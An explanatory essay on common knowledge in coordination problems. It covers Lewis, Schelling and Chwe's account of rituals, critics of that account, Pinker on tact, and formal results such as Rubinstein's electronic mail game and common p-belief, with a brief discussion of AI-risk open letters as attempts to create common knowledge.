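# Common knowledge, public statements and rituals as coordination devices

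## Coordination problems and what it means for everyone to know that everyone knows

In a coordination problem, each person wants to take part in a joint action only if enough others do. Strikes, protests and open letters often have this form, as does wearing fancy dress to a party. People need good information about the action, but they also need to know what the others know, and the others need to know that they know it. Philosophers and game theorists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The game theorist Michael Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argued that ceremonies, rallies and media events produce common knowledge.

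Two employees, Ana and Ben, work on the same dangerous machine. If both go to the manager and refuse to run it, the firm will repair it. If only one goes, the manager will dismiss the complaint and remember who made it. Each would go if the other went, and neither wants to exploit the other. The table below shows their payoffs, with Ana's first in each cell.

| | Ben joins | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
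| **Ana joins** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ana stays out** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Staying out gives Ana 2 for certain. Joining gives her 3 if Ben joins and 0 if he does not. If she thinks he will join with probability p, joining is worth 3p to her on average, which is more than 2 only when p is above two-thirds. At 60% she stays out, although she would much rather that they both complained. Ben makes the same calculation about her. Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if neither person can do better by changing course alone. Here there are two equilibria, one where both join and one where both stay out. The second is worse for both, but staying out is still the best choice for each if they expect the other to stay out.

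The two-thirds threshold depends on these particular payoffs. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis worked through cases with other thresholds. When two people care only about making the same choice, any confidence above one half is enough, but when a failed attempt would be very bad, a person may need more than nine-tenths. Lewis treated the confidence required as a measure of how hard coordination is. In his extreme case, a millionaire offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but keeps whatever arrives if even one does not. Lewis thought it practically certain that the millionaire would never have to pay, whatever the men did to reassure each other, and said he would keep his own $10. Much smaller groups have the same difficulty. If Ana's complaint needed ten colleagues instead of one, all deciding independently, she would have to be just over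 96% sure of each of them to be two-thirds sure of them all.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

People fail to act together for other reasons too. Suppose one complaint were enough to get the machine repaired, but the manager still punished whoever made it. Ana would then do best to keep quiet and let Ben complain. In the table, this changes only the payoff for staying out while the other joins, which rises from 2 to 4.

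| | Ben joins | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana joins** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana stays out** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ben joins, Ana gets 4 by staying out and 3 by joining. If Ben stays out, she gets 2 by staying out and 0 by joining. She does better by staying out whatever he does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. Learning more about Ben does not change Ana's best choice. She may know that he is as worried as she is, that he would like both of them to complain, or even that he is already on his way to the manager's office, and she still gains by staying out.

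The philosopher David Hume described a case of each kind in 1740. In the first, two men rowing a boat do not much mind how fast they row as long as they keep the same rhythm, and they fall into one without promising each other anything. In the second, two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help or much of the crop will rot. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the farmer with the later crop works out that her neighbour would have nothing to gain by returning her help. She therefore does not help him, he does not help her, and the corn rots because they understand each other so well.

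The difference affects what people can achieve by talking. Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. Lewis pointed out that in a coordination problem it can be enough for people to tell each other their present intentions, even if each openly keeps the right to change plans later. In the first table, if Ana says she will join but means to stay out, she gets 2 whether or not Ben believes her, so she has no motive to mislead him. In the second table she would gain by misleading him, since her payoff rises from 2 to 4 if he goes to the manager alone. Ben therefore has some reason to listen to her in the first case and very little in the second. A solemn enough promise might work in either case, but it would do so by changing the payoffs, because Ana would now have a broken promise on her conscience if she stayed out. Lewis regarded that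 as getting rid of a coordination problem rather than solving it.

In real situations the payoffs are not given, and people often disagree about whether a group of employees or governments is closer to the first table or the second. Those who think it is closer to the first will find a non-binding public statement much more promising.

### The same news by letter and by loudspeaker

In a variant of the first table, complaining makes sense only if the machine really is faulty. An inspector finds that it is. How he passes on this news matters as much as the news itself.

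Suppose the inspector writes separately to Ana and Ben, and neither letter mentions anyone else. Each letter is a private signal, meaning information that one person receives without others seeing that they have it. Ana and Ben now both know that the machine is faulty. This is shared knowledge (philosophers more often say "mutual knowledge"), which means that everyone knows the fact but may not know that the others know it. Ana cannot tell whether the inspector also wrote to Ben. If he wrote only to her, her knowledge is private and Ben does not know about the fault. If she thinks there is an even chance that Ben got a letter, joining is worth at most half of 3, or 1.5, so she is better off with her certain 2. Ben reasons the same way, so neither joins, even though both know about the fault and would like to act together.

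Now suppose that the inspector lists both recipients at the foot of each letter. Ana can see that he wrote to Ben, but not whether Ben read that far. If Ben didn't, he is in the same position as if he had received a separate letter and will probably stay out, so she should too. Even if she is sure that he read the list, she may wonder whether he is sure that she did. If both could take it for granted that every letter arrives and that everyone reads to the last line, the list would remove these doubts. Similarly, Van Eijck and Sietsma observe that everyone copied openly on an email sees the same list of names, whereas blind copies create no common knowledge of who received it.

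Finally, suppose the inspector reads out his finding over the canteen loudspeaker while Ana and Ben are sitting at the same table. Each hears it, sees the other hear it, and sees that the other has noticed. The announcement is a public signal, information that everyone receives and can see the others receive. The fault in the machine is now common knowledge, which means everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows about it, and so on without end.

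In the formal definition, K¹(A) means "everyone knows A", K²(A) means "everyone knows K¹(A)", and in general Kᵐ(A) means "everyone knows Kᵐ⁻¹(A)". Shared knowledge of A requires only K¹(A), while common knowledge requires Kᵐ(A) for every m. The separate letters get Ana and Ben to K¹, listing the recipients gets them to K² if both read carefully, and the loudspeaker gets them to every level at once.

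Lewis thought that people rarely have expectations about expectations beyond about the fourth layer, but he argued that a short list of conditions can generate the whole endless series. Some event happens, in this case the announcement, and everyone knows that it happened. Anyone who knows that it happened can tell that everyone else knows it too, and can conclude that the machine is faulty. If people also know that they draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, every higher layer follows. Ana does not have to think through the layers, as long as she would find none missing if she did.

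Lewis later called his term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people hold in common may not be knowledge, or even true. If the inspector had tested the wrong machine, his announcement would still have sent Ana and Ben to the manager's office.

The loudspeaker announcement doesn't guarantee that Ana and Ben will leave their posts, either. Even when the fault is common knowledge, both staying is still an equilibrium, because each should stay if they expect the other to. The announcement removes one reason for Ana to doubt Ben, which is that he might not have heard. Each still needs some other reason to expect the other to act on what they heard.

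### Schelling's focal points and Lewis's conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people find such expectations when they cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined two strangers who have to meet in New York City but have not agreed on a time or place. When he informally surveyed his students, many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that he had designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. He called such answers focal points, solutions that stand out as the natural ones even though nobody has arranged them. A focal point must be conspicuous enough that people notice it and expect each other to notice it, but it need not be a good solution. The inspector would provide one if he ended his announcement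 with "the manager is in her office at noon".

Lewis combined Schelling's games with Hume's rowers to explain how conventions last. For Lewis, a regularity in behaviour is roughly a convention when everyone follows it, expects everyone else to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided the others do. His full definition adds that all this must be common knowledge. Driving on the right in the United States is the standard example. A solution stands out because it worked last time, so a convention can last long after people have forgotten how it started.

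Bad arrangements can last in the same way. Lewis used Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay together, but who can each catch a rabbit alone and eat badly. He argued that if they always split up to hunt rabbits, that is a convention too. By the same reasoning, when nobody in a workforce ever complains, it may be that every worker would complain if they expected others to join in.

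Critics have objected to nearly every part of this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists critics including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, who reject the requirement of common knowledge. Their objection has some force against requiring common knowledge for every settled habit, since large populations keep up conventions without there ever being a single moment when everyone watched everyone else learn them. It has less force in Ana and Ben's case, where two people with something to lose have to break a habit at the same time.

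### Persuasion and participation

A public statement can change two kinds of belief in the people who hear it. The persuasion effect is a change in what they believe about the subject of the statement, such as whether a machine is faulty. The participation effect is a change in what they believe about how many others agree or would act. Chwe makes a closely related distinction between the "content" of a ceremony and its "publicity".

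In the first table, persuasion changes the payoffs and participation changes p. If Ana learns that the machine is even worse than she feared, so that getting it repaired is now worth 4 to her instead of 3, the confidence she needs in Ben drops from two-thirds to one half. She might then join without having changed her mind about Ben. Alternatively, she might learn nothing new about the machine but see Ben nodding along to the announcement and raise her estimate of his joining from 60% to 80%, which would also be enough.

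An announcement can change what people do even when it tells them only what they all already know, as an old puzzle shows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two of the diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face but their own, so they all know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then realises that the other would have wiped her face straight away if she had seen only clean faces. Since the remaining diners are clean, each concludes that her own face must be messy, and both wipe at the second ring. Neither could have reasoned this way without the cook's announcement.

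Outside of puzzles, the two effects tend to occur together. A list of expert signatures under a warning shows a reader how many people agree, and it is also evidence that the warning is right. A reader who changes her mind because of the list may assume that many others have too. The clearest evidence of a participation effect therefore comes from people who agreed with the statement before they saw it, or from comparing the same content delivered in private and in public.

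Some organisers of open letters have said that they want to create common knowledge. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed in 2023, the organisers wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They also wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and well-known people had come to take those risks seriously. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* used nearly the same phrase in 2025, again about a number of people. The 2023 statement is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and it gives no argument. A reader who had never considered the matter could be persuaded only by the standing of the signatories. A researcher who was already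 worried, but thought that hardly any of her colleagues were, had more to learn from it. She could see how many of them shared her worry, though not what any of them would do about it.

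## Chwe's argument about rituals and public events

People learned who was on their side through marches, dances, shared oaths and royal processions long before anyone collected signatures. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe argued that such events create common knowledge across a whole society, as the canteen loudspeaker did for Ana and Ben.

Chwe starts from the claim that submitting to an authority is a coordination problem. Each person is more willing to support a ruler the more others do, even without any loyalty to the ruler. Chwe quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that if everyone in a group believes the rest will obey a particular person, they will all obey that person. Opposing a ruler is also a coordination problem, since demonstrators in a large crowd are more likely to succeed and less likely to be arrested. Anyone who wants to keep a ruler in power or remove one therefore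 needs a way to create common knowledge, such as a public ceremony.

A public gathering meant to support authority can also help people rebel against it. The anthropologist Abner Cohen described Friday midday prayers in Islam as a show of allegiance to the political order and an ideal occasion for starting a rebellion, because all the men of the community are there. Crowds at public executions sometimes rescued the condemned man.

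Chwe also discusses Ricardo Lagos, who went on live Chilean television and accused General Pinochet of torture and assassination. Thousands of Chileans had been saying much the same in private for fifteen years, so few viewers can have learned anything new about Pinochet. But they learned that everyone else watching had heard the accusation too. They also learned that a prominent man was willing to risk making it publicly, which may have mattered just as much.

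Governments can try to avoid such moments. Egyptians rioted in 1977 when Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread, and later governments shrank the loaves little by little instead. Each customer could notice that her own loaf was smaller without knowing how many others had noticed. In Chwe's view, this replaced a public signal with many private ones. But a gradual change is also harder to notice, so the example doesn't show whether the tactic worked because customers didn't know what others had noticed or because fewer of them noticed at all.

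### The bus, the circle and the dance

To show where communication can fail, Chwe imagines two co-workers on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each gets a payoff of 6 if they both get off, 4 for staying on the bus and 0 for getting off alone. Each is equally likely to be awake or asleep, and hears the shout only if awake. If they are both awake and facing each other, each can see that the other heard, and getting off together is an equilibrium.

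Now suppose one of them is facing away. She hears the shout but can't tell whether her colleague is awake. Getting off gives her at best an even chance of 6, which is worth 3 on average, so she stays on. He can see that she is awake but works out that she will stay, so he stays too. They miss the drink although both heard the invitation and wanted to go.

Chwe thinks the nearest thing to eye contact for a larger group is a circle in which everybody faces inwards. He finds such circles in the kivas of Chaco Canyon in New Mexico, which were round, partly underground rooms where villagers probably held rituals, and in the council chamber of Fort Worth, Texas. The organisers of festivals in the French Revolution valued the circle as a symbol of unity, but they also had a practical reason for using it. According to the historian Mona Ozouf, they were obsessed with amphitheatres, where the spectators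 could all see one another. When they converted churches for civic ceremonies, they removed the side chapels so that people could take in the whole space at a glance. Edward Durrell Stone, the architect of Fort Worth's city hall, likewise wanted members of the public to see each other's reactions. The festivals and the city hall are better evidence than the kivas that people chose circles for this purpose, because the kivas' builders left no account of their intentions.

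Chwe explains the repetition in ritual language similarly. Repeating a message makes it more likely that everyone gets it, and listeners who notice the repetition can be confident that the others have got it too. A fixed order of words has the same advantage, because someone whose attention wandered during the opening lines still knows what the others heard. Dancing works even better, because everyone can see when a dancer stops paying attention and spoils the pattern.

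The anthropologist Maurice Bloch explained the formality of ritual differently. In ordinary conversation people can answer in many ways, but in a ritual each line allows hardly any choice of reply. "You cannot argue with a song," he wrote. A chant could easily both restrict replies in this way and create the common knowledge that Chwe describes.

### Why kings went on tour

Clifford Geertz, another anthropologist, held that ceremonies give rulers power by linking them to their society's deepest beliefs. He compared three sets of royal progresses, the tours on which monarchs showed themselves to their subjects. He likened these tours to a wolf or tiger spreading its scent through its territory. In sixteenth-century England, townsmen dressed up as virtues for Elizabeth I, who stood for the Protestant virtues. In fourteenth-century Java, where people pictured the world as a set of nested circles,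 King Hayam Wuruk appeared in the middle of his procession with a princess for each point of the compass. Moroccan kings kept moving to help allies and punish opponents, because Moroccans believed that a man truly possessed only what he could defend.

Rulers whose subjects held very different beliefs all toured their realms. Chwe argues that they did so because only a limited number of people can gather in one place, so a king who travels can appear before far more of them. Each onlooker sees the neighbours watching and knows that people further along the road have seen the same thing or soon will. By contrast, an animal that smells a rival's scent learns to avoid that spot but doesn't know how far the trail extends.

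Geertz still has a strong case. The crowd at a progress learns that everyone has seen the king, but their existing beliefs determine whether they see him as a defender of the faith, the centre of the universe or a dangerous man to cross. Chwe accepts this, saying that Hayam Wuruk's subjects would not have understood Elizabeth's progress and that nobody can completely separate the content of a ceremony from its publicity. People need to know how others will interpret what they have all seen. In 1976, for example, a proposal for a federal court of Islamic law brought Nigeria close to religious conflict. The political scientist David Laitin found that Yoruba Christians did not feel threatened, because they knew that Yoruba Muslims would not take it as a call to arms.

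Content and publicity can also reinforce each other. In a television advertisement for Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, a girl counts daisy petals, the count turns into a nuclear countdown, and a bomb explodes. The advertisement never mentions Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, who had supported the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Chwe suggests that viewers who thought of Goldwater anyway would have realised that other viewers were thinking of him too.

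The French revolutionaries tried to change everyday habits as well as ceremonies, introducing the metric system and a calendar with ten-day weeks. The historian William Sewell attributed these reforms to the revolutionaries' ideology, which called for a rational order of space and time. Chwe adds that people who could not tell how many of their neighbours supported the new government could at least see that their neighbours had accepted its weights and measures. The same reasoning applies to reforms that people ignored. France gave up the new calendar at the start of 1806, and anyone who had seen their neighbours keep to the seven-day week would have had a good idea of how little support the calendar had.

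### Bentham's prison and its chapel

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon, in which cells form a ring around a central tower. Guards in the tower can see every prisoner, but blinds and smoked glass hide the guards, and partitions keep the prisoners from seeing one another. Michel Foucault saw it as the model of a modern kind of power based on surveillance, whereas older rulers had relied on spectacle.

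Chwe looks instead at what the prisoners know about each other. The partitions make a revolt difficult, since prisoners could not overpower the guards without what Bentham called "a concert among minds". Hiding the guards also makes a revolt harder. If the tower were open, every prisoner could see a guard fall asleep and would know that the others could see it too. Stateville prison in Illinois had an open tower, and its warden, Joseph Ragen, posted extra guards elsewhere because every prisoner could see when the man in the tower turned his back.

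Bentham also put a chapel above the guards' quarters, so that prisoners could attend services without leaving their cells. Foucault ignored the chapel, but Chwe thinks it made the panopticon partly a place of ritual. He adds that the surveillance is common knowledge, because each prisoner can tell from the building that all the others are under the same watch.

That last step is open to doubt, because a festival creates common knowledge by letting people see each other, while this prison apparently creates it by preventing them from doing so. Chwe can reply that the facts are different, since the prisoners have common knowledge of the guards' power and not of each other's discontent. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a theorist can look at the building first and then choose which fact is common knowledge.

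### Durkheim and the excitement of crowds

Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, stressed how gathering affects people's feelings. He called the excitement of a large assembly "collective effervescence". Some later writers looked for its cause in the nervous system and argued that rhythm and repetition put everyone into the same pleasant state.

Chwe, who describes his own argument as based on "cold" rationality, replies that if rhythm were enough, people could enjoy it separately at home. He also doubts that crowds think and feel as one. The sociologist Richard Berk followed in detail an unplanned demonstration against the Vietnam War, where about 250 students milled around a barricade, many of them arguing about whether it was a good idea. Some rituals don't need a crowd. Jewish families hold the Passover seder in separate homes, and someone who sings the national anthem alone can feel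 united with others just by knowing they are singing it too.

This works better against the nervous-system theories than against Durkheim. The lone singer's feelings may still be what makes her loyal, even if they depend on what she knows about other people. In *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* (2002), Chwe told the journalist Virginia Postrel that a wedding matters because the guests see that other people know about the marriage, and that nobody would hold one "by just sending a fax to everybody". But a fax that listed all its recipients would provide much of that knowledge at very little cost. If it would still be a poor substitute, guests must get something else from being in the room.

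Artificial crowd noise on televised football also fits Chwe's argument awkwardly. In *The Ruffian, Special Edition*, Ian Leslie wrote that he chose to switch it on while watching a match, although he knew it was fake. He suspected Chwe would explain this by saying that rituals assure us others are watching the same game. But Leslie couldn't learn from a recording how many people were watching. The noise more likely affected his feelings.

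In *Ringing the First Bell*, the anthropologist Patrick Heady (2015) allowed for both explanations. In 2002 he filmed the ceremony that opens the school year in the Russian village of Kalikino. The pupils stood in order of age around a square, facing inwards. The new six-year-olds walked round the inside holding a parent's hand, and later walked round again holding hands with the oldest pupils, who led them into the school. Everyone could see that everyone else had heard the rules, and Heady thought this would help the children anticipate how others would behave.

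He also thought that the music and the crowd made them more receptive, and that pupils who recited verses praising good behaviour would come to believe them a little more, both of which are persuasion effects. Heady also saw the ceremony as a rite of passage that gave each child a new status, and thought it renewed the school as an institution.

Feelings might also give people a reason to join in that Chwe's model leaves out. Even when the two co-workers on the bus can see each other, both may stay on, just as Ana and Ben might both stay at their posts. Excitement could tip people towards joining in by making it more enjoyable or by making them more hopeful that others will join in too. Chwe agrees that such feelings are important in rituals and objects only to treating them as the defining feature.

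### Explaining ceremonies after the fact

Almost any ceremony that has lasted gets people to attend to the same thing at the same time, so Chwe can nearly always say that it creates common knowledge. His argument can also fit whatever people do afterwards, because obedience and rioting both count as coordination, and inaction counts as staying in the other equilibrium.

Juliette Rouchier (2002), reviewing the book for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, complained that Chwe could explain his observations only "ex post" because he neglected history and the symbols that societies already have. This is a little unfair, since he has a section on precedent. In it he explains, also after the fact, that by October 1989 as many as 325,000 East Germans knew when and where to protest without being told, because the Nikolai Church in Leipzig had held peace prayers every Monday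 since 1982.

Rouchier also pointed out that people who want to know what others think can ask them, as small groups of activists do. That is probably enough for a dozen people who know each other, and in a separate model of social networks Chwe finds that close-knit groups have an advantage. But asking is slow when an action needs thousands of people, and dangerous under a dictatorship.

The best defence of the book came from the economist Vincent Crawford (2002), who argued in the *Journal of Economic Literature* that common knowledge is so demanding a condition that institutions which meet it often have a very unusual design with no other plausible purpose. The churches without side chapels fit this argument well, but most of the other cases have other plausible purposes, since repetition makes words easier to remember, people sitting in a circle can hear each other better, and people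 enjoy dancing. Wenzel Matiaske (2008), in an otherwise favourable review for *management revue*, found several of the cases brief and anecdotal. He also thought that Chwe needed firmer grounds for dividing products into social and non-social ones, a distinction on which Chwe's study of television advertising depends.

Even if a ceremony is useful for coordination, that may not be why people keep holding it. This explanation is more plausible for a royal progress, where somebody planned the route and wanted a crowd, than for the rituals of the Ndembu of Zambia, which may never have had a planner. The anthropologist Victor Turner noted that many African peoples hold rituals most often when a small community is in danger of splitting up. This fits Chwe's theory well, since that is when people most need reassurance that others still accept the rules, but it would also fit Durkheim's.

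To avoid circularity, Chwe needs predictions that his rivals would not make. One is that a message should have different effects in private and in public, but only when people care what others do. In *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015) he gives an example from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet because a daughter with unbound feet would struggle to find a husband. The practice lasted more than a thousand years but collapsed within a generation once families began to pledge publicly that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie also found that campaigns against female genital cutting generally fail when they try to persuade people one by one, and work when whole groups of villages renounce the practice together.

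These comparisons are much more informative than another anecdote about a procession, but they don't isolate the effect of publicity, because a pledge also changes the payoffs. A family that breaks it loses face, and each family that commits its sons makes it easier for the others to keep their word. Experiments can hold these payoffs constant, and Chwe's 2013 afterword covers some experiments, according to Booktopia's description.

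### Pinker on tact and public shaming

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2025), in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, applied the idea to much smaller events. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, the boy who says that the emperor is naked turns what every onlooker can already see into common knowledge. Pinker credits Chwe with explaining why companies launch certain products during the Super Bowl, and agrees that many apparently mindless rituals solve coordination problems, but he is more interested in how people think. Like Lewis, he doubts that people work through the layers of "I know that you know". He thinks they sense that the fact is "out there".

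Chwe had already noticed that people sometimes go out of their way to avoid common knowledge. A hotel butler who walks in on a naked woman may say "Pardon me, sir" to leave her unsure what he saw. Pinker bases a theory of tact on this behaviour. He argues that common knowledge is what confirms or ends a relationship, and that people use hints and euphemisms because these, unlike blunt statements, don't create it. For example, a man might hint to a colleague that he would like to take her to dinner, and she might pretend not to understand. She knows what he meant, and he probably knows that she knows, but they can carry on as colleagues as long as neither is sure how much the other has understood. This would be much harder if he had asked outright and she had refused.

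Pinker also uses common knowledge to explain social-media shaming mobs and academic cancel culture. If a norm is a kind of convention, it lasts because people expect each other to keep it. Breaking it privately does little damage to that expectation, but if someone breaks it in front of a large audience and nobody objects, everyone can see that nobody objected, and the norm may start to weaken. People who care about the norm then have a reason to express outrage in front of the same audience, even if the offence itself did little harm. However, the size of the mob is poor evidence of how many people believe in the norm, since some may join in only because they fear being shamed next.

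In *Steven Pinker — the problem with 'common knowledge'*, John Maier (2025) listed bank runs, jokes, nuclear deterrents, show trials and clumsy attempts at seduction among the things Pinker tries to explain. Pinker expected to be suspected of "explanatory megalomania" and denied it.

Other reviewers criticised Pinker's manner more than his theory. Michael Marshall (2025), in *New Scientist*, praised his clear explanations of logic puzzles but found some of his asides "asinine". Dennis Duncan (2025), in *The Naked Truth*, wrote that "a book can be bad without its thesis being untrue". He found the material clear and well organised but disliked Pinker's habit of putting himself into it. He noticed, for instance, that Pinker compares Bill Gates's giving favourably with Steve Jobs's in a book that thanks Gates and carries his endorsement.

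A more serious problem is that Pinker uses common knowledge to explain both why people speak out and why they keep quiet. Unless he can predict which they will do, either outcome will seem to confirm the theory. For tact, at least, he can predict that people will be most indirect when a plain refusal would damage a relationship they want to keep.

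## How much knowledge of each other's knowledge joint action needs

Chwe's argument depends on common knowledge, which by definition has endless layers of "she knows that I know". People rarely think through more than a few layers, and a few are not always enough. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published an example in which a thousand layers do no more good than one. That same year, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that people can do without certainty as long as they have enough confidence at every layer.

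### Aumann's definition

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge without listing each layer of knowledge about knowledge, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Morris Friedell's work of 1969 came earlier. Aumann's test starts with the situation people are actually in, then adds every situation that one of them cannot rule out, then every situation that someone in one of those could not rule out, and so on until there is nothing new to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation in the collection.

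When the inspector wrote separately to Ana and Ben, Ana could not rule out that he had written only to her. If he had, Ben could not have ruled out that the machine was working. A situation in which the machine works therefore enters the collection at the second step, so the fault is not common knowledge. After the loudspeaker announcement, every situation that Ana or Ben considers possible includes the announcement, so the collection never includes one in which the machine works.

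Aumann's test ignores how likely the situations are. The fault is not common knowledge whether the chance that Ben's letter went astray is one in a million or one in two.

### The electronic mail game

Computer scientists had already described this difficulty in a story about two generals who can win only by attacking together, and whose messengers may be captured. In the version in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), the first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends word to the second. The second sends back a confirmation, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. No number of confirmations can guarantee that they attack together, because whoever sent the last message never learns whether it arrived.

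Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a general who would settle for very good odds of coordinating, instead of a guarantee, may be unable to get them.

Ana and Ben's payoffs can illustrate his argument. Suppose the machine has an even chance of being faulty, and the inspector tells only Ana what he found. If it is faulty, her computer automatically sends Ben's computer a message. His computer acknowledges the message, hers acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 10% chance of going missing. Ana and Ben then each see how many messages they have received and decide separately whether to go to the manager. As before, each gets 3 if they both complain about a real fault, 2 for staying out and 0 for complaining alone. Complaining about a working machine also brings 0.

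If the machine is faulty, the exchange can end in any of these ways, and the list goes on for ever.

| Message that goes missing | Chance | Ana has received | Ben has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's first | 9% | 0 | 1 |
| Ana's second | 8.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's second | 7.3% | 1 | 2 |

If Ben receives nothing, there is a 91% chance that the machine works. Joining is worth less than 0.3 to him even if he is sure that Ana would complain about a real fault, so he stays out.

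If Ana knows about the fault but receives no reply, she is in one of the first two rows. There is a 10 in 19 chance, or about 53%, that her own message was lost, in which case Ben has heard nothing and will stay out. The probability that he joins is therefore at most 47%. Ana needs it to be at least two-thirds, so she stays out too.

Suppose Ben has received one message. He is in the second or third row, and there is a 53% chance that his reply never reached Ana. He has worked out that she stays out if she hears nothing back, so he stays out as well. If Ana has received one reply, she sees a 53% chance that Ben has received only one message and will stay out, so she stays out too. The same reasoning applies after each extra message because the chance that the last reply was lost stays at 53%, so neither of them ever joins, however many messages arrive.

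More reliable e-mail would not help. If only one message in a thousand were lost, a sender who got no reply would still think there was a slightly more than 50% chance that her own message had been lost.

Rubinstein found this conclusion hard to believe. With a 10% loss rate, at least 17 messages get through about one time in six, and it would be odd for two people not to attack after that. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagined a general explaining to the Queen that he had not attacked because "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready".

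The result also depends on Ana needing to be more than half sure of Ben. If staying out were worth 1 instead of 2, she would need to be only one-third sure, so 47% would be enough. They could then both join whenever her first message arrived. Morris and Shin show more generally that when a general needs less than even odds that the other will attack, there is an equilibrium in which they nearly always attack together, whatever system of messages they use, provided the enemy was likely enough to be unprepared.

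A binding agreement would also work. Suppose Ana committed in advance to complain about any fault she learned of, and Ben committed to complain if he got at least one message. When the machine was faulty, she would average 2.7 and he 2.9, and both would be better off than if they stayed out. Without the commitment, Ana would want to back out as soon as she failed to get a reply.

### Common p-belief

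An even simpler remedy is to switch off the replies. Ana's computer sends one message, which Ben has a 90% chance of getting. If he joins whenever he gets it, joining is worth 2.7 to her, so she joins. Ben knows this, so he joins too if the message arrives. The risk of losing the first message is still 10%, but Ana's estimate of it no longer rises to 53% when she hears nothing, because she isn't expecting a reply.

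Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed the idea of common p-belief, which explains the difference. Here p can be any probability. A fact is common 0.9-belief if everyone is at least 90% sure of it, everyone is at least 90% sure that they all are, and so on without end. Nobody has to be certain at any layer. When Ana's single message arrives, the fault is common 0.9-belief, but in the exchange with automatic replies it is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

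They also showed that common p-belief can replace common knowledge. If joining is strictly the best choice for each person when the facts are common knowledge and the others join, it is still the best choice when the facts are only common p-belief, as long as p is close enough to 1.

For an example closer to Chwe's public events, suppose the inspector puts up a notice on the canteen screen if and only if the machine is faulty. Ana and Ben each have a 95% chance of seeing it, independently of each other, and both know this. Each plans to join after seeing the notice and to stay out otherwise. If Ana sees it, there is a 95% chance that Ben saw it too, so joining is worth 0.95 × 3, or 2.85, which is more than her certain 2. If she doesn't see it, the machine is probably fine and she should stay out. The same goes for Ben, so neither can do better by changing course alone, and the plan is an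 equilibrium.

When there is a fault, they go to the manager together about 90% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases, one of them goes alone and gets nothing. With common p-belief this can still happen, but rarely enough that going is worth the risk.

One event gives Ana and Ben 95% confidence at every layer, so their confidence doesn't fall to 90% at the second layer and lower after that. If they both saw the notice, each is 95% sure that they both did. Game theorists call such an event 0.95-evident. Monderer and Samet used such events to define common p-belief without an endless list of layers, as Kajii and Morris (1997) explain in *Common p-Belief*. As in Lewis's account of common knowledge, Ana doesn't have to think through the layers.

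As with the loudspeaker announcement, both staying out also remains an equilibrium, because the notice doesn't make either of them expect the other to act on it.

Group size also matters. If Ana needed all ten colleagues to see the notice and join her, the chance that they would is only about 60%, and she would stay out. If she needed any eight of the ten, the chance would be nearly 99%. A large group can therefore use a public event that some members miss, as long as the action doesn't need everybody.

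### Where a little doubt still does damage

The canteen notice works so well partly because people either see it or miss it. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied games in which each player instead gets a slightly inaccurate estimate of how much the joint action is worth. Morris and Shin report that these games have the same implications as the endless exchange of confirmations. A player whose estimate barely justifies joining has to allow for the other player's estimate being a little lower, and the other player has to do the same. The shrinking Egyptian loaves fit this pattern, since each customer knew only roughly how much smaller the bread had become.

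Uncertainty about when a message arrives can be just as harmful. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, a message is sure to arrive, but it may arrive at once or a moment later. The generals have no synchronised clocks, and attacking alone even briefly is very damaging. The first general wants to wait a moment longer after sending the message than the second waits after receiving it, in case it was slow. The second wants to wait as long as the first, in case it was fast. No pair of delays satisfies both generals, so neither ever attacks. Synchronised clocks and an agreed hour of attack would remove the problem.

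Holding several meetings may not be a good substitute for bringing everyone together. *Faulty Communication* extended Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two people who meet publicly but never all at once. Someone who attended one meeting may still doubt what happened at another, which supports Chwe's emphasis on large gatherings.

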